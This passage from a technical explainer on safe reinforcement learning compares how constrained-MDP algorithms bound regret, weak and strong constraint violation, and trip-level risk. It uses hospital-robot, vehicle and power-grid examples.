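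They then tested the standard formulation on a simulated vehicle in four environments with obstacles, called Simple, Simple-Slit, Zigzag and Balls. The vehicle had 15 steps to reach a target without touching an obstacle and had to succeed with a probability of 60%. The cost was its total speed. Over 1,000 simulations in each environment, successful runs had an average cost between 9.21 and 16.38, while failed runs had an average cost of less than 1. Many of the vehicles that failed had hardly moved from the start.

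Allowing more failures did not lower the average cost of successful runs in the Simple-Slit environment. When Schmid and colleagues varied the required probability of success, only the number of vehicles that stayed at the start changed.

In these tests, failing mostly meant standing still, which would make a delivery robot late but wouldn't injure anyone. The fishery failure is more worrying because it is the very harm the limit was supposed to prevent.

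### Optimising only the safe runs

Whether this behaviour is a fault depends on the task. Schmid and colleagues give the example of an office that reaches 26°C in summer instead of 23°C. The discomfort soon passes, so it can be reasonable to accept some of it for a lower energy bill. But an airline should not count the fuel saved on a flight that crashes as a saving.

The proposed remedy is to minimise the cost of safe runs only. If only unsafe runs were left out, a policy could lower its total cost by making high-cost runs unsafe, so the optimiser can also leave out high-cost safe runs. A run counts if it is safe and its cost is below a cut-off, and the runs that count must make up at least 1 − ε of all runs. Making an uncounted run unsafe therefore changes neither the total cost nor whether the constraint is met. To apply the cut-off, the system has to track its running cost as part of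 the state.

In the minimal example, always trying is now as good as tossing the coin. It succeeds on half of all runs, and the optimiser can meet the 25% requirement by counting only half of those successes. To break such ties, Schmid and colleagues solve a further problem that picks the safest of the optimal policies. They found no noticeable ties in the larger simulations, which gave these average costs:

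| Environment | Standard, failed runs | Standard, successful runs | Remedy, failed runs | Remedy, successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.96 | 16.38 | 6.85 | 16.23 |
| Simple-Slit | 0.68 | 16.23 | 6.75 | 14.31 |
| Zigzag | 0.72 | 13.30 | 6.83 | 12.63 |
| Balls | 0.73 | 9.21 | 4.10 | 7.04 |

Under the remedy, failed runs had a substantial cost because the vehicles were heading for the target. They failed while taking short cuts close to obstacles, which also lowered the cost of successful runs by 1% in the Simple environment and 24% in Balls. The average cost over all runs rose by 1% to 27% because the vehicles no longer saved energy by abandoning the target.

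These policies came from dynamic programming with a known model. Schmid and colleagues trained policies for the same objective with reinforcement learning. The vehicles still made real attempts, but their successful runs had a higher cost than under the standard formulation in three of the four environments, so the better objective didn't make up for the weaker optimisation.

Part of the difficulty comes from minimising a cost, because a dropped run then counts as zero, the best possible score. If the objective is instead to maximise a reward that can't be negative, such as seconds saved, zero is the worst possible score. The engineers could then cancel the robot's reward for the whole trip if any step is unsafe, and the robot would never gain by failing. In the example with two stretches, the robot would no longer have a reason to drive fast after an unsafe first stretch, but it would have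 no reason to drive slowly either.

### When some failures are worse than others

Neither change protects people for the rest of a trip that has already failed. Schmid and colleagues describe the standard formulation as suited to tasks that restart after a fixed time, repeat indefinitely, and have constraints that no longer matter once violated. The last condition holds for an aircraft that has crashed, but not for a robot that has passed too close to one patient, because it will still encounter others.

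A limit on the chance of an unsafe trajectory doesn't account for how bad a failure is, so a single near miss, a collision and a trip with 100 unsafe stretches all count the same.

The engineers can make up for some of this by also limiting the expected number of unsafe steps. Once the flag is part of the state, both this number and the chance of an unsafe trip are linear in the occupancy measure, so the linear programme can enforce both limits. With ε = 1% and a budget of 0.02 unsafe steps per trip, a policy that fails on 1% of trips can average at most two unsafe steps per failed trip, which rules out the policy whose failed trips have 100.

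They can also set separate limits for different kinds of failure, such as 1% for coming within half a metre of someone and 0.001% for touching them. The robot would then still have a reason to avoid hitting anyone after a near miss. Contact always involves coming too close, so the robot only needs to record whether the worst event so far is a near miss, a contact or neither.

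## What regret and violation bounds guarantee

Engineers who know the transition probabilities can compute a policy that meets the limit before the robot moves. A learning robot has to drive to estimate those probabilities, and its early policies may break the limit. Theorems about such learners usually bound the total regret and the total violation over K episodes, where violation measures how far the learner's policies exceed the limit. Most use the expected-cost limit, E[C] ≤ d.

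### Weak and strong violation

Let J_k be the expected total cost of the policy that the learner uses in episode k, and let [x]₊ be x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The weak violation after K episodes is

[(J_1 − d) + … + (J_K − d)]₊

and the strong violation is

[J_1 − d]₊ + … + [J_K − d]₊

In the weak version, an episode below the limit cancels an episode above it. The strong version adds up only the excesses.

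A learner can have zero regret and zero weak violation while half of its policies break the limit. In the earlier example, crossing the entrance hall leads to 0.8 unsafe steps on average and going round to 0.2, with a budget of 0.5. Suppose the robot crosses on every odd trip and goes round on every even one. The odd trips are 0.3 over the limit and the even trips 0.3 under it, so after 1,000 trips these cancel to give a weak violation of zero, while the strong violation is 150. The regret is also zero if gains can cancel losses in the same way, because the robot saves 60 seconds on half its trips and none on the others, which matches the best policy's average of 30.

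Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, give a similar example and show that the pattern occurs in practice. It arises because algorithms that adjust a penalty on cost can oscillate. They ran a standard algorithm of this type on randomly generated problems with five states, five actions and five steps, and its policies kept breaking the limit throughout. A higher learning rate made the oscillations faster but not smaller.

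Weak violation is still the right measure for some harms, such as tyre wear, where the hospital only cares about the total. The expected total cost of the whole learning period, J_1 + … + J_K, is at most Kd plus the weak violation. Strong violation matters when a later safe trip can't make up for a dangerous one.

### Totals that grow as √K

Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta proved the results that later work builds on, in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*. Their algorithms are optimistic. They treat an unfamiliar action as more rewarding and less dangerous than the data suggest, so the learner tries it and finds out afterwards if it was too dangerous. Both regret and violation grow as √K, apart from logarithmic factors. The violation bound covers strong violation for the algorithms that solve a linear programme, but only weak violation for those that adjust a Lagrange multiplier.

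A total excess of order √K means that the average per episode shrinks as 1/√K, although the total keeps growing. The factor multiplying √K also matters. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives these bounds as H²√(S³AK) for S states, A actions and H steps per episode. With 50 states, two actions and 100 steps, this is 5 million times √K, ignoring constants and logarithms. No policy can have more than 100 unsafe steps per trip, so the bound is uninformative until K reaches about 2.5 billion trips.

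These are worst-case bounds, and a real learner may do much better. But the engineers can't use the theorem to promise that it will.

### Planning with a known safe policy

A learner can avoid violations if the engineers give it a strictly safe policy to start with, meaning one whose expected cost is below the budget by some margin m. Liu and colleagues define zero violation as

P(J_k ≤ d for every k from 1 to K) ≥ 1 − δ

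Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, counts how often the robot has taken each action in each state at each step. From these records it estimates the average reward, the average cost and the transition probabilities. If N is the number of visits, the margin of error for each estimate is

β = √(Z/N), where Z = ln(16S²AHK/δ)

With probability at least 1 − δ, all the estimates are within their margins in all K episodes.

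The algorithm then plans with a pessimistic cost, which is the estimated cost plus (1 + HS)β. The β term allows for error in the estimated cost, and the HSβ term allows for error in the estimated transitions, since each of the S next-state probabilities may be off by β and each next state can add at most H to the later cost. The algorithm is optimistic about reward and adds a larger multiple of β to its estimate, because a learner that avoided everything unfamiliar would never discover a better route. A linear programme finds the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is within the budget. The policy's true cost can't exceed its pessimistic cost, so it is also within the budget.

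Suppose early data give pessimistic cost estimates of 1.2 for crossing the hall and 0.3 for going round. The robot may then cross on at most 22% of its trips, because 0.78 × 0.3 + 0.22 × 1.2 is about 0.5, and it saves 13 seconds on average. With more data, the estimates might fall to 0.9 and 0.22, which would let it cross on 41% of trips, compared with a true limit of 50%, and save 25 seconds on average.

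At first, the margins of error are so wide that no policy's pessimistic cost estimate is within the budget. OptPess-LP therefore uses the known safe policy until the pessimistic estimate of that policy's cost falls below the midpoint between its true cost and the budget. If the safe policy is to go round, at a cost of 0.2, and the budget is 0.5, the midpoint is 0.35.

The margin m also determines how much the learner can explore after that. Suppose the best policy's true cost equals the budget, its pessimistic cost is u above the budget, and the safe policy's cost is known exactly. The largest share of the best policy that the learner can mix in is

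m / (m + u)

When u = 0.1, this share is 75% if m = 0.3 but only 9% if m = 0.01. The regret bound therefore contains a factor of 1/m, and its main term is H³√(S³AK)/m.

Later algorithms lowered this bound while keeping zero violation. *DOPE* replaced S³ with S². According to *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), an algorithm by Yu and colleagues also reduced H³ to H^2.5. With 50 states, two actions, 100 steps and m = 0.3, the main term of Liu and colleagues' bound falls below the largest possible loss only after about 280 trillion trips, compared with 56 billion for Yu and colleagues' bound.

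These numbers come from the algorithm as well as the proof, because OptPess-LP uses the same margins of error to decide how the robot drives. Suppose going round takes the robot through the same 100 states and actions on every trip, which is the easiest case to learn. The 100 margins, each multiplied by 5,001, must add up to less than 0.15 before the algorithm can consider another policy. This takes hundreds of trillions of trips. Until then, the robot has zero violation because it does only what the engineers already knew to be safe.

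A safe policy with a small margin need not slow learning down forever. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, distinguish the margin m of the policy that the engineers supply from ρ, the largest margin that any policy has. Their algorithm, MA-OPS, first looks for a policy with a margin of at least ρ/2, and it stays within the limit during the search. It then explores with that policy as its new safe baseline. The regret is of order

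√K/ρ + 1/(mρ)

if we leave out logarithms and the numbers of states, actions and steps. With m = 0.01, ρ = 0.3 and a million episodes, this is about 3,700, while a bound of √K/m would be 100,000. Zuo and Stradi also prove that no algorithm that meets the limit in every episode can improve on this dependence on K, m and ρ, apart from logarithmic factors. Their theorem even allows the losses to change arbitrarily from one episode to the next.

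### Very large and continuous state spaces

The linear programmes grow with the number of states, so they become impractical for a robot with a camera or many sensors. Kitamura and colleagues instead describe each state and action by n known features and assume that the transition probabilities are linear in them. The bound and the computing time then don't depend on the number of states.

Kitamura and colleagues' algorithm also puts a weight on cost, but it sets the weight before the robot drives. It repeatedly halves the range of possible weights until it finds a low one at which the policy's pessimistic cost is within the limit. If even the highest weight fails this check, the robot uses the known safe policy. This happens at most on the order of n³H⁴·ln(K)/m² times, where m is again the margin.

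With high probability, every policy is within the limit, and the main term of the regret is H⁴√(n⁵K)/m. The theorem assumes a fixed starting state and a single constraint. With exact estimates, raising the penalty weight on the constraint always makes the policy safer, so searching over the weight works. Two constraints would require a search over two weights, and Kitamura and colleagues leave that case open.

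For continuous systems, the model-based guarantee from Vignola and colleagues likewise limits the expected total cost of every policy, while the one from Cordiano and colleagues limits the chance that a run is ever unsafe.

### Learning without a known safe policy

If the engineers can't supply a safe policy, some violations are unavoidable. The theorems then assume only that a strictly safe policy exists.

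Liu and colleagues' second algorithm for this case, OptPess-PrimalDual, tightens the budget to d − ε_k in episode k, where ε_k shrinks over time. Early policies may exceed the limit, but the tightened budget in later episodes offsets the excess, so the weak violation stays below a constant however long the learner runs. The learner still has to know the expected cost of some strictly safe policy, though not the policy itself.

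Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2023), in *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation*, obtain a constant bound on a measure of violation that involves more averaging. Their learner starts with a prior distribution over the possible transition probabilities, and in each episode it plans as if one random draw from its current beliefs were true. The bound averages the violation over the prior, so a learner could exceed the limit in one hospital if it were far enough under the limit in other hospitals that are plausible under the prior.

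Müller and colleagues gave the first strong bound for an efficient algorithm that adjusts a penalty for unsafe steps. To damp the swings in the policy and the penalty, they add a small reward for random choices and a small term that discourages high penalties. In the hall example, an ordinary planner switches abruptly between the two routes at a penalty of 100 seconds per unsafe step. With a suitable reward for randomness, the robot might cross on 73% of trips at a penalty of 90, 50% at 100 and 27% at 110. Because the policy changes gradually with the penalty, both can converge.

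The added terms also shift the solution slightly, so they must shrink as K grows, which slows the method down. Strong regret and strong violation are both of order K^0.93. If strong violation is at most V, then at most V/e episodes can exceed the limit by e or more, because each one adds at least e to the total.

If e is 0.1 unsafe steps per trip and V = √K, at most 1% of the policies in a million episodes can exceed the limit by that much. With V = K^0.93, the same calculation gives a bound of 3.8 million episodes, which is more than the total and so rules out nothing. The bound would fall to 1% of episodes only at about K = 10^43. In simulations, Müller and colleagues got better results than the theorem suggests by using settings they chose by experiment. They report that with the theorem's settings, any benefit takes many episodes to appear.

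The engineers can use this count to bound how many policies exceed the real limit, d. If they give the algorithm a budget of d − e, any policy that exceeds d is over the tighter budget by at least e. If V = √K, there are a million episodes, e = 0.032, and some policy is strictly safe under the tighter budget, then at most about 3.2% of the policies exceed d.

Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, present FlexDOME, an algorithm whose strong violation is constant up to logarithmic factors and whose strong regret grows as K^(5/6). Like OptPess-PrimalDual, it tightens the budget by a safety margin that shrinks over time. But under strong violation, caution in one episode can't make up for an error in another, so the margin in each episode must cover the error expected in that episode. FlexDOME's errors shrink at least as fast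 as K^(−1/6), up to logarithmic factors, and its margin shrinks at the same rate.

The constant is very large because the proof allows for a violation of H in each episode of an initial phase whose length grows as H^18. The total grows as H^19, which is about 19 trillion for H = 5 and 10^38 for H = 100, ignoring other factors. Zuo, Wang and He tested FlexDOME with H = 5 and multiplied its safety margin by 0.00001 because the theoretical value was too cautious. Violations stayed close to zero, but the theorem doesn't cover the algorithm with this smaller margin.

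The table gives the main terms without logarithmic factors. Here m is the margin of the known safe policy, or of a safe policy that the theorem assumes exists.

| Work | Safe policy known? | Regret | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues | No | H²√(S³AK) | H²√(S³AK), strong or weak |
| Liu and colleagues, OptPess-LP | Yes | H³√(S³AK)/m | Zero |
| *DOPE* | Yes | H³√(S²AK)/m | Zero |
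| Kitamura and colleagues | Yes | H⁴√(n⁵K)/m | Zero |
| Liu and colleagues, OptPess-PrimalDual | No | H³√(S³AK)/m | Constant, weak |
| Kalagarla and colleagues | No | H^2.5·√(S²AK)/m | Constant, weak, averaged over a prior |
| Müller and colleagues | No | K^0.93 times a polynomial in H | K^0.93 times a polynomial in H, strong |
| Zuo, Wang and He | No | K^(5/6) times a polynomial in H | Constant of order H^19, strong |

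Some engineers care only about the policy they will use after learning. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* gives the number of episodes needed to find a policy whose reward is within η of the best. This number is of order SAH³/η² if the policy's expected cost may exceed the limit by up to η, and SAH⁵/(η²ρ²) if it must not exceed the limit at all, where ρ is again the largest margin. With H = 100 and ρ = 0.3, the stricter requirement takes about 110,000 times as many episodes.

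### The theorems in plain sentences

Every theorem here contains an average over the chance events during a trip, such as people stepping out of doorways. The third column below gives the other source of randomness.

| Work | Plain sentence | What else is random | Episodes covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues, linear programmes | The policies' excesses over the limit add up to at most order √K. | The data | All K in total, without cancelling |
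| Efroni and colleagues, price-based | The policies' expected costs add up to at most Kd plus order √K. | The data | All K in total, with cancelling |
| Liu and colleagues, OptPess-LP; *DOPE*; Kitamura and colleagues; Zuo and Stradi; Vignola and colleagues | Every policy the learner uses has an expected cost within the limit. | The data | Each one, from the first |
| Liu and colleagues, OptPess-PrimalDual | The policies' expected costs add up to at most Kd plus a constant. | The data | All K in total, with cancelling |
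| Kalagarla and colleagues | On average over plausible worlds, the expected costs add up to at most Kd plus a constant. | The data and the true transition probabilities | All K in total, with cancelling |
| Müller and colleagues | The number of policies more than e over the limit is at most of order K^0.93/e. | The data | All but a share that shrinks as K grows |
| Zuo, Wang and He | The policies' excesses over the limit add up to a constant, apart from logarithms. | The data | All K in total, without cancelling |
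| *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* | The final policy has an expected cost within the limit, or slightly over it in the relaxed version. | The data | Only those after learning |

Each sentence in the table holds with high probability over the data the learner collects, except in the row for Kalagarla and colleagues, who average over the data instead.

### Zero violation and a single run

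These bounds don't limit the number of unsafe steps in an individual trip. If the budget is 0.5 unsafe steps per trip, a policy that takes one unsafe step on every second trip has zero violation because it meets the budget on average, even though half of its trips exceed it.

Even the term "hard constraint" can refer to an average. Zuo and Stradi use it for a limit that every policy must meet in every episode, in expected cost. S-OPS, an earlier algorithm that they build on, meets this limit by choosing at random between two policies at the start of each episode. If the new policy has a pessimistic cost w above d and the safe policy has a cost b, it picks the safe one with probability

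(w − d) / (w − b)

With w = 0.8, b = 0.2 and d = 0.5, this is one half. The expected cost before the coin toss is at most 0.5, so the violation is zero. But in half of the episodes the robot follows a policy whose expected cost may be 0.8. Zuo and Stradi consider this an advantage, because the learner can collect data on a policy before determining whether it is safe.

The robot that alternates between crossing the hall and going round has a strong violation of 0.3 on every second trip, while a robot that chooses by tossing a fair coin has none. Over a month, patients in the hall would meet both robots about equally often. Their strong violations differ only because the coin toss is part of a single policy, whereas the alternating robot switches between two policies.

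The expected-cost limit doesn't always fit the examples that researchers use to motivate it. Kitamura and colleagues argue that a per-step limit would be too strict for a drone, which can use a lot of energy for a short time as long as it doesn't drain its battery. But their theorem limits expected energy use, so the battery may still run out on a particular flight. Preventing this would require an almost-sure limit on total energy use.

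### Charging only for the first failure

The same theorems can cover unsafe trips if the engineers add the flag described earlier and charge a cost of 1 only for the first unsafe step. J_k is then the probability that trip k is unsafe, and the budget is ε. For OptPess-LP, the theorem becomes:

P(every policy used in K episodes has a trip risk of at most ε) ≥ 1 − δ

Even in this version, accidents can happen with zero violation. With ε = 1% and 1,000 trips, at most about ten trips are unsafe on average. If every policy is exactly at the limit, the chance that all 1,000 trips are safe is about 0.004%.

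The expected number of unsafe trips during learning is at most Kε plus the weak violation, so a weak bound is enough for a hospital that wants to limit total accidents. Strong violation shows whether some trips were much riskier than the limit allows.

Most of the assumptions of OptPess-LP still hold. The new cost is still between 0 and 1 at each step, and every trip starts with the flag at 0. The flag doubles the number of states, which multiplies the main term of the regret bound by √8, or about 2.8. The pessimistic cost includes a factor of HS to allow for a later cost of up to H. A trip can now cost at most 1 in total, so a factor of S is enough to keep the guarantee, and the margins of error can be smaller.

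Using a flag, however, requires the robot to know for certain whether each step was unsafe. Liu and colleagues allow noise in the cost readings because the errors average out over many visits, but a flag doesn't average its readings. If the sensor reports a near miss that didn't happen, the robot treats the rest of the trip as already unsafe and may drive less carefully.

Kitamura and colleagues' theorem also requires features that describe the flag. If the engineers know which states and actions are unsafe, they can build these features from two copies of the original n features and one feature that marks the first failure. One copy is used when the flag will be 0 after the step, and the other when it will be 1. The transitions and the new cost are linear in these 2n + 1 features, so the theorem applies after rescaling.

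The known safe policy is the hardest part to supply. Its trip risk must be below ε, so its margin can't be larger than ε. If crawling has a trip risk of 0.2% and the limit is 1%, the margin is 0.008, compared with 0.3 in the hall example. This makes the main term of the regret bound about 38 times larger, on top of the factor of 2.8 for the extra states. The engineers would also need 1,497 clean trips to show with 95% confidence that the risk of crawling is at most 0.2%, and the theorem's δ doesn't include the remaining 5% chance of error.

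Theorems that assume only that a strictly safe policy exists have the same difficulty. The length of FlexDOME's initial phase grows as the inverse ninth power of the largest margin, so reducing that margin from 0.3 to 0.008 makes the phase about 150 trillion times longer.

The theorems do not apply when the limit is zero. Kitamura and colleagues point out that a ban on unsafe steps is a special case of their constraint, in which every unsafe step has a cost and the limit is zero. Their theorem requires a strictly safe policy, meaning one whose expected cost is below the limit, but no policy can have an expected cost below zero.

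An optimistic learner also tends to choose unfamiliar actions, and after a near miss it can try them for the rest of the trip without increasing the cost that the theorem bounds.

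## Whether a limit on trajectory risk can be learned

The first-failure flag turns a trip limit into an expected-cost limit, so theorems about expected cost already show that an algorithm can learn under a trip limit, given enough trips. Yet Lu and Yi say that researchers widely regard trajectory limits as harder to learn. One reason is that a blend of two safe policies can be unsafe. Suppose a trip has two stretches, driving fast on either one always causes a near miss, and the hospital counts a trip as unsafe if it has two near misses. One policy drives fast only on the first stretch and another only on the second, so neither ever has an unsafe trip. A blend of the two that drives fast on each stretch with probability one half has an unsafe trip a quarter of the time. All three policies have the same expected cost, one near miss per trip.

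"Hard to learn" can mean that the engineers need too much data to estimate the risk, or that they need too much computing time to find the best policy, even if they know every probability. Older results don't settle how much data they need. For example, *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2015) proves that its algorithms for chance constraints converge to locally optimal policies, but the engineers can't work out from convergence alone how many trips they need. In a September 2026 paper, Lu and Yi answer the questions of data and computing time separately.

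### A pessimistic table

The method starts from the table described earlier, in which q(s, b, h) is the chance of overspending from state s at step h with remaining budget b. A discounted run never ends, so the method cuts the table off at a late step and sets aside part of the budget for later costs. With γ = 0.99 and costs of at most 1 per step, setting aside 0.1 is enough to cover all costs after step 691.

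The engineers could fill in the table exactly if they knew the transition probabilities. Instead, they draw n random next states for every state-action pair and record how often each one occurs. If P̂(s′) is the observed share of next state s′, the confidence set for that pair contains every distribution p with

Σ P̂(s′) · ln( P̂(s′) / p(s′) ) ≤ κ, where κ = [(d₀ − 1)·ln(n + 1) + ln(SA/δ)] / n

The left-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly p fits the observed shares. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and d₀ is a known limit on how many next states any action can lead to.

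Each entry of the pessimistic table then uses the distribution in the set that makes overspending most likely:

q̄(s, b, h) = max over p of Σ p(s′) · q̄(s′, b − charge, h + 1)

Suppose 20 of 1,000 samples led to a state with someone in a doorway, and the other 980 led to a clear corridor. The chance of an unsafe trip is 10% from the occupied doorway, the highest entry for that step and budget, and 0.5% from the clear corridor. Weighting these chances by the observed shares gives an entry of 0.69%. With 50 states, two actions, d₀ = 2 and δ = 5%, the confidence set includes probabilities of up to 5.4% for the occupied doorway. This raises the entry to 1.01%, just over a 1% limit. With 100,000 samples in the same proportions, the highest probability in the set is 2.3% and the entry falls to 0.72%.

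The set also allows for next states that the engineers have never seen. After 1,000 samples, such a state could still have a probability of up to 1.4%.

Averaging the entry for the start of the trip over the possible starting states gives an upper bound on the policy's risk. Lu and Yi call this bound a Bellman distributional certificate, after the Bellman recursion, which works backwards from later values.

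### One confidence set for every policy

The engineers want to choose a policy after seeing the data, which invalidates a simple test of that policy on the same data. Accurate risk estimates for all policies at once would avoid this problem, but there are too many policies. With 50 states, 200 budget levels and 100 steps, a policy specifies an action in each of a million situations, so two possible actions give 2^1,000,000 policies. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, estimating all their risks together would take about 190,000 times as many samples as estimating one.

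Lu and Yi need the union bound only over the 100 state-action pairs. With probability at least 1 − δ, all 100 confidence sets contain the true transition probabilities. If they do, no entry in the pessimistic table is lower than the true one, whatever the policy. The proof works backwards from the last step, where the two tables agree. If the pessimistic entries are at least as high as the true ones at step h + 1, the same holds at step h, because the maximum is taken over a set that includes the true distribution.

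The argument holds for all policies at once, so the engineers may use the data to find the most rewarding policy that passes. As in the bandit proofs, a single random event covers every later choice. The budget levels and steps don't require extra confidence sets, because the chance that someone steps out of a doorway doesn't depend on how much of its budget the robot has spent.

With probability at least 1 − δ over the samples, any policy the algorithm returns has a trip risk of at most ε. This holds for any number of samples. If there are too few, the algorithm may find no policy that passes, in which case it returns "unresolved".

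### How much data a good policy needs

More data are necessary to find a policy that is good as well as safe. Let η be the loss of reward the engineers will accept, and let m be a safety margin. Lu and Yi compare the learner with the best policy whose risk, calculated with rounded costs, is at most ε − m. If d₀ is fixed, the total number of samples that suffices is of order

SA · [ 1/((1 − γ)³η²) + 1/((1 − γ)m²) ]

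apart from logarithmic factors. The first term is the amount of data needed to learn a good policy with no safety limit at all. The second is the extra amount needed to certify the risk.

The proof keeps the second term small by bounding the error over the whole run at once. The KL divergences of the H steps add up to at most Hκ, so by Pinsker's inequality the error in any probability, including a policy's risk, is at most √(Hκ/2). This bound grows as √H, whereas adding up the errors of the individual steps would give a bound that grows in proportion to H.

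Lu and Yi also prove a lower bound with the same dependence on S, A, γ, η and m, so no algorithm can do much better across all problems of this kind. The safety part of the proof uses problems in which one action in each state is slightly safer than the rest. Suppose one action fails with probability 0.25% at each of 100 steps and another with probability 0.26%. Their risks of failing at least once over the run are about 22.1% and 22.9%. Telling the two actions apart takes on the order of 0.0025/0.0001² = 250,000 samples of each, and the learner must do this in nearly every state.

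The permitted risk in these hard problems is around 20%. Rare failures have a smaller variance, so the lower bound doesn't show that a 1% limit needs as much data as the formula gives. But the margin can't exceed ε, so the upper bound becomes very large for strict limits.

The closest earlier result is from Yi, Lu and Wu (2025), in *On the Optimal Deterministic Policy Learning in Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. They estimate the risk of each policy separately, and their bound is of order

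S²A · (1 − γ)⁻⁴ · (1/η² + 1/m²)

Ignoring constants and logarithms, with 50 states, two actions, γ = 0.99, η = 0.5 and m = 0.2%, the earlier bound requires about 10^17 samples and the new bound about 3 billion. Some of the improvement comes from assuming that each action has few possible next states. The new bound contains a factor of d₀, which would equal S if every state could follow every other, and the bound would then scale with S² again.

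These results are favourable on the data question, but they depend on strong conditions. The learner must know the rewards, the costs and d₀, and must be able to sample any state-action pair on request. The guarantee covers only the final policy. Small random variations in the robot's position could violate the limit on next states unless the engineers divide the corridor into coarse squares. The theorem covers only deterministic policies, which never choose at random, and assumes a planner that can find the best certified policy.

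With a first-failure flag, the expected-cost algorithm OptPess-LP can keep the trip risk of every policy it uses within the limit while it learns from ordinary trips, but the engineers must first give it a safe policy.

### Why planning can still be hard

Lu and Yi prove that finding the best deterministic policy under a chance constraint is NP-hard, so the planner they assume is unlikely to be efficient in every case. Their proof uses the knapsack problem, as McMahan and Zhu's does for anytime constraints. It scales up the rewards and costs to cancel the discounting. Nothing in the constructed problem is random, so a policy overspends either always or never, and any limit ε below 1 requires the chosen items to fit in the knapsack. The learner knows the whole problem from the start, so the difficulty is entirely computational.

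This is consistent with the earlier result that a linear programme finds the best policy once the state includes a flag. That programme has variables for every combination of state and memory. A flag only doubles the number of states, but the total weight of the items can take so many values that a programme tracking it becomes enormous. Randomising doesn't remove this difficulty, because a random policy still has to choose valuable sets of items, and these must fit on at least a share 1 − ε of its runs.

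The linear programme also allows random choices, which can make planning easier even when the memory is small. Suppose each trip goes to one of three wards with equal probability. The slow route to each ward is safe, and the trip limit is 1%.

| Ward | Seconds saved by the fast route | Risk of the fast route |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 1.8% |
| B | 45 | 1.5% |
| C | 45 | 1.5% |

The average risk is within the limit if the risks for the three wards add up to at most 3%. A deterministic robot does best by taking the fast route to B and C, which saves an average of 30 seconds per trip. A robot that can randomise does best by taking the fast route on every trip to A and on 80% of trips to B, which saves an average of 32 seconds.

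To find the random policy, the engineers can rank the wards by seconds saved per unit of risk and allow fast routes in that order until they use up the limit. For the deterministic policy, they have to compare sets of wards, which is the knapsack problem again. There are eight sets for three wards but about 10^15 for 50.

Finding a nearly optimal deterministic policy is easier. McMahan's polynomial-time method handles limits on expected cost, so it also works for a trip limit once the state includes the flag. For limits on a total cost, the running time of Lu and Yi's planner may grow in proportion to the number of combinations of rounded budget levels. With 200 levels per budget, two budgets give 40,000 combinations and three give 8 million.

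The linear programme finds random policies, but Lu and Yi's sample bound covers only deterministic ones, so the learning result doesn't fully cover the planning result. Considering only deterministic policies can also reduce the reward, as the coin-flipping policies of Shen and colleagues illustrate. In one of Lu and Yi's small artificial problems, with a 13% limit, the best deterministic policy of the kind they considered had a return of 4.40, while a numerical search found a random policy with a return of 4.51.

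### The battery test

Lu and Yi also tested their method on a simulated electricity network, the IEEE 14-bus system, with a storage battery at one of its 14 connection points. Each of the 176 states combines the battery's charge, the time of day and the demand for power. The five actions charge or discharge the battery at different rates or leave it idle. The safety cost measures how badly the power lines are overloaded, and the constraint limits the probability that its discounted total exceeds 0.30 to at most ε = 0.15.

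Lu and Yi compared this limit with a limit on expected cost. By Markov's inequality, an expected cost of at most 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045 is enough to meet the chance constraint. The expected-cost method could also choose at random between policies at the start of each run. Both methods used the same kind of confidence sets. They ran 60 trials at each sample size.

With up to 1,000 samples per state-action pair, neither method produced a policy. With 1,500, the chance-constrained method produced one in 59 of the 60 trials, with a return of 4.45213. With 5,000, it found the best policy in the candidate set in all 60 trials, with a return of 4.46376. The expected-cost method produced no policy until it had 20,000 samples per pair, when its mean return was 4.45271. With a million, its mean return was 4.45489, close to the maximum of 4.45525 it could achieve if the transition probabilities were known.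 All 599 policies produced by the chance-constrained method met the limit.

The remaining difference in return, 0.0085, is about 0.2%. It comes from using Markov's inequality to convert the limit on risk into a limit on expected cost, so better data wouldn't remove it. The same conversion reduced return much more in the artificial problem with the 13% limit. With 8 million samples per pair, the chance-constrained method had a mean return of 4.40 and the expected-cost method 3.91. An early failure there has a cost of almost 1, twice the threshold of 0.5, and a late failure adds to the expected cost even though it doesn't break the limit. Both tests measure the loss from this particular conversion, and an expected-cost limit on the first overspending would have been exact.

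In the battery test, 5,000 samples per pair were enough, whereas the theorem requires about 10 billion for the 0.35% margin used. But the test had only 145 candidate policies, so the planner could check each one, and a union bound over them would have required little extra data. The test therefore shows that the certificates can work with moderate amounts of data, but it doesn't cover planning or learning with a very large set of policies.

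### Learning directly from trips

Engineers often can't list all the states, let alone sample each one. Policy-gradient methods don't require either, because they describe the policy with adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. After a batch of runs, the algorithm estimates from the data how to change the parameters to increase the reward, and adjusts them in that direction.

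Lu and Yi give a method of this kind for random policies. It penalises the policy when its estimated risk is above a tightened limit. The theorem about its reward guarantees only that the policy approximately meets the conditions for a local optimum, so a much better policy may exist. The safety guarantee comes from the test on fresh trajectories mentioned earlier. For one constraint, the test requires 2·ln(2/δ)/m² trajectories, or 602,267 for m = 0.35% and δ = 5%. In the artificial problem, training took 168 million trajectories. The candidate policy overspent on 12.62% of the test trajectories, and it passed the test because this rate was still below the 13% limit after adding 0.175 percentage points for error. The policies that generated the training data did not have this safety guarantee.

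Mestres and colleagues (November 2026) bound the violation during training as well. Let V be the amount by which a policy's risk exceeds the limit, so that a negative V means the policy is safe. After each batch of runs, their algorithm estimates V and its gradient g, and picks the update ξ closest to the one that would best improve the reward, subject to

αV + g·ξ + (β/2)|ξ|² ≤ 0

where α and β are positive settings. The algorithm multiplies ξ by a step size h before changing the parameters. Suppose hα is 0.1. If the policy's estimated risk is 0.4 percentage points below the limit, the update may raise it by at most about 0.04 points. If it is 0.4 points above the limit, the update must lower it by at least about 0.04 points.

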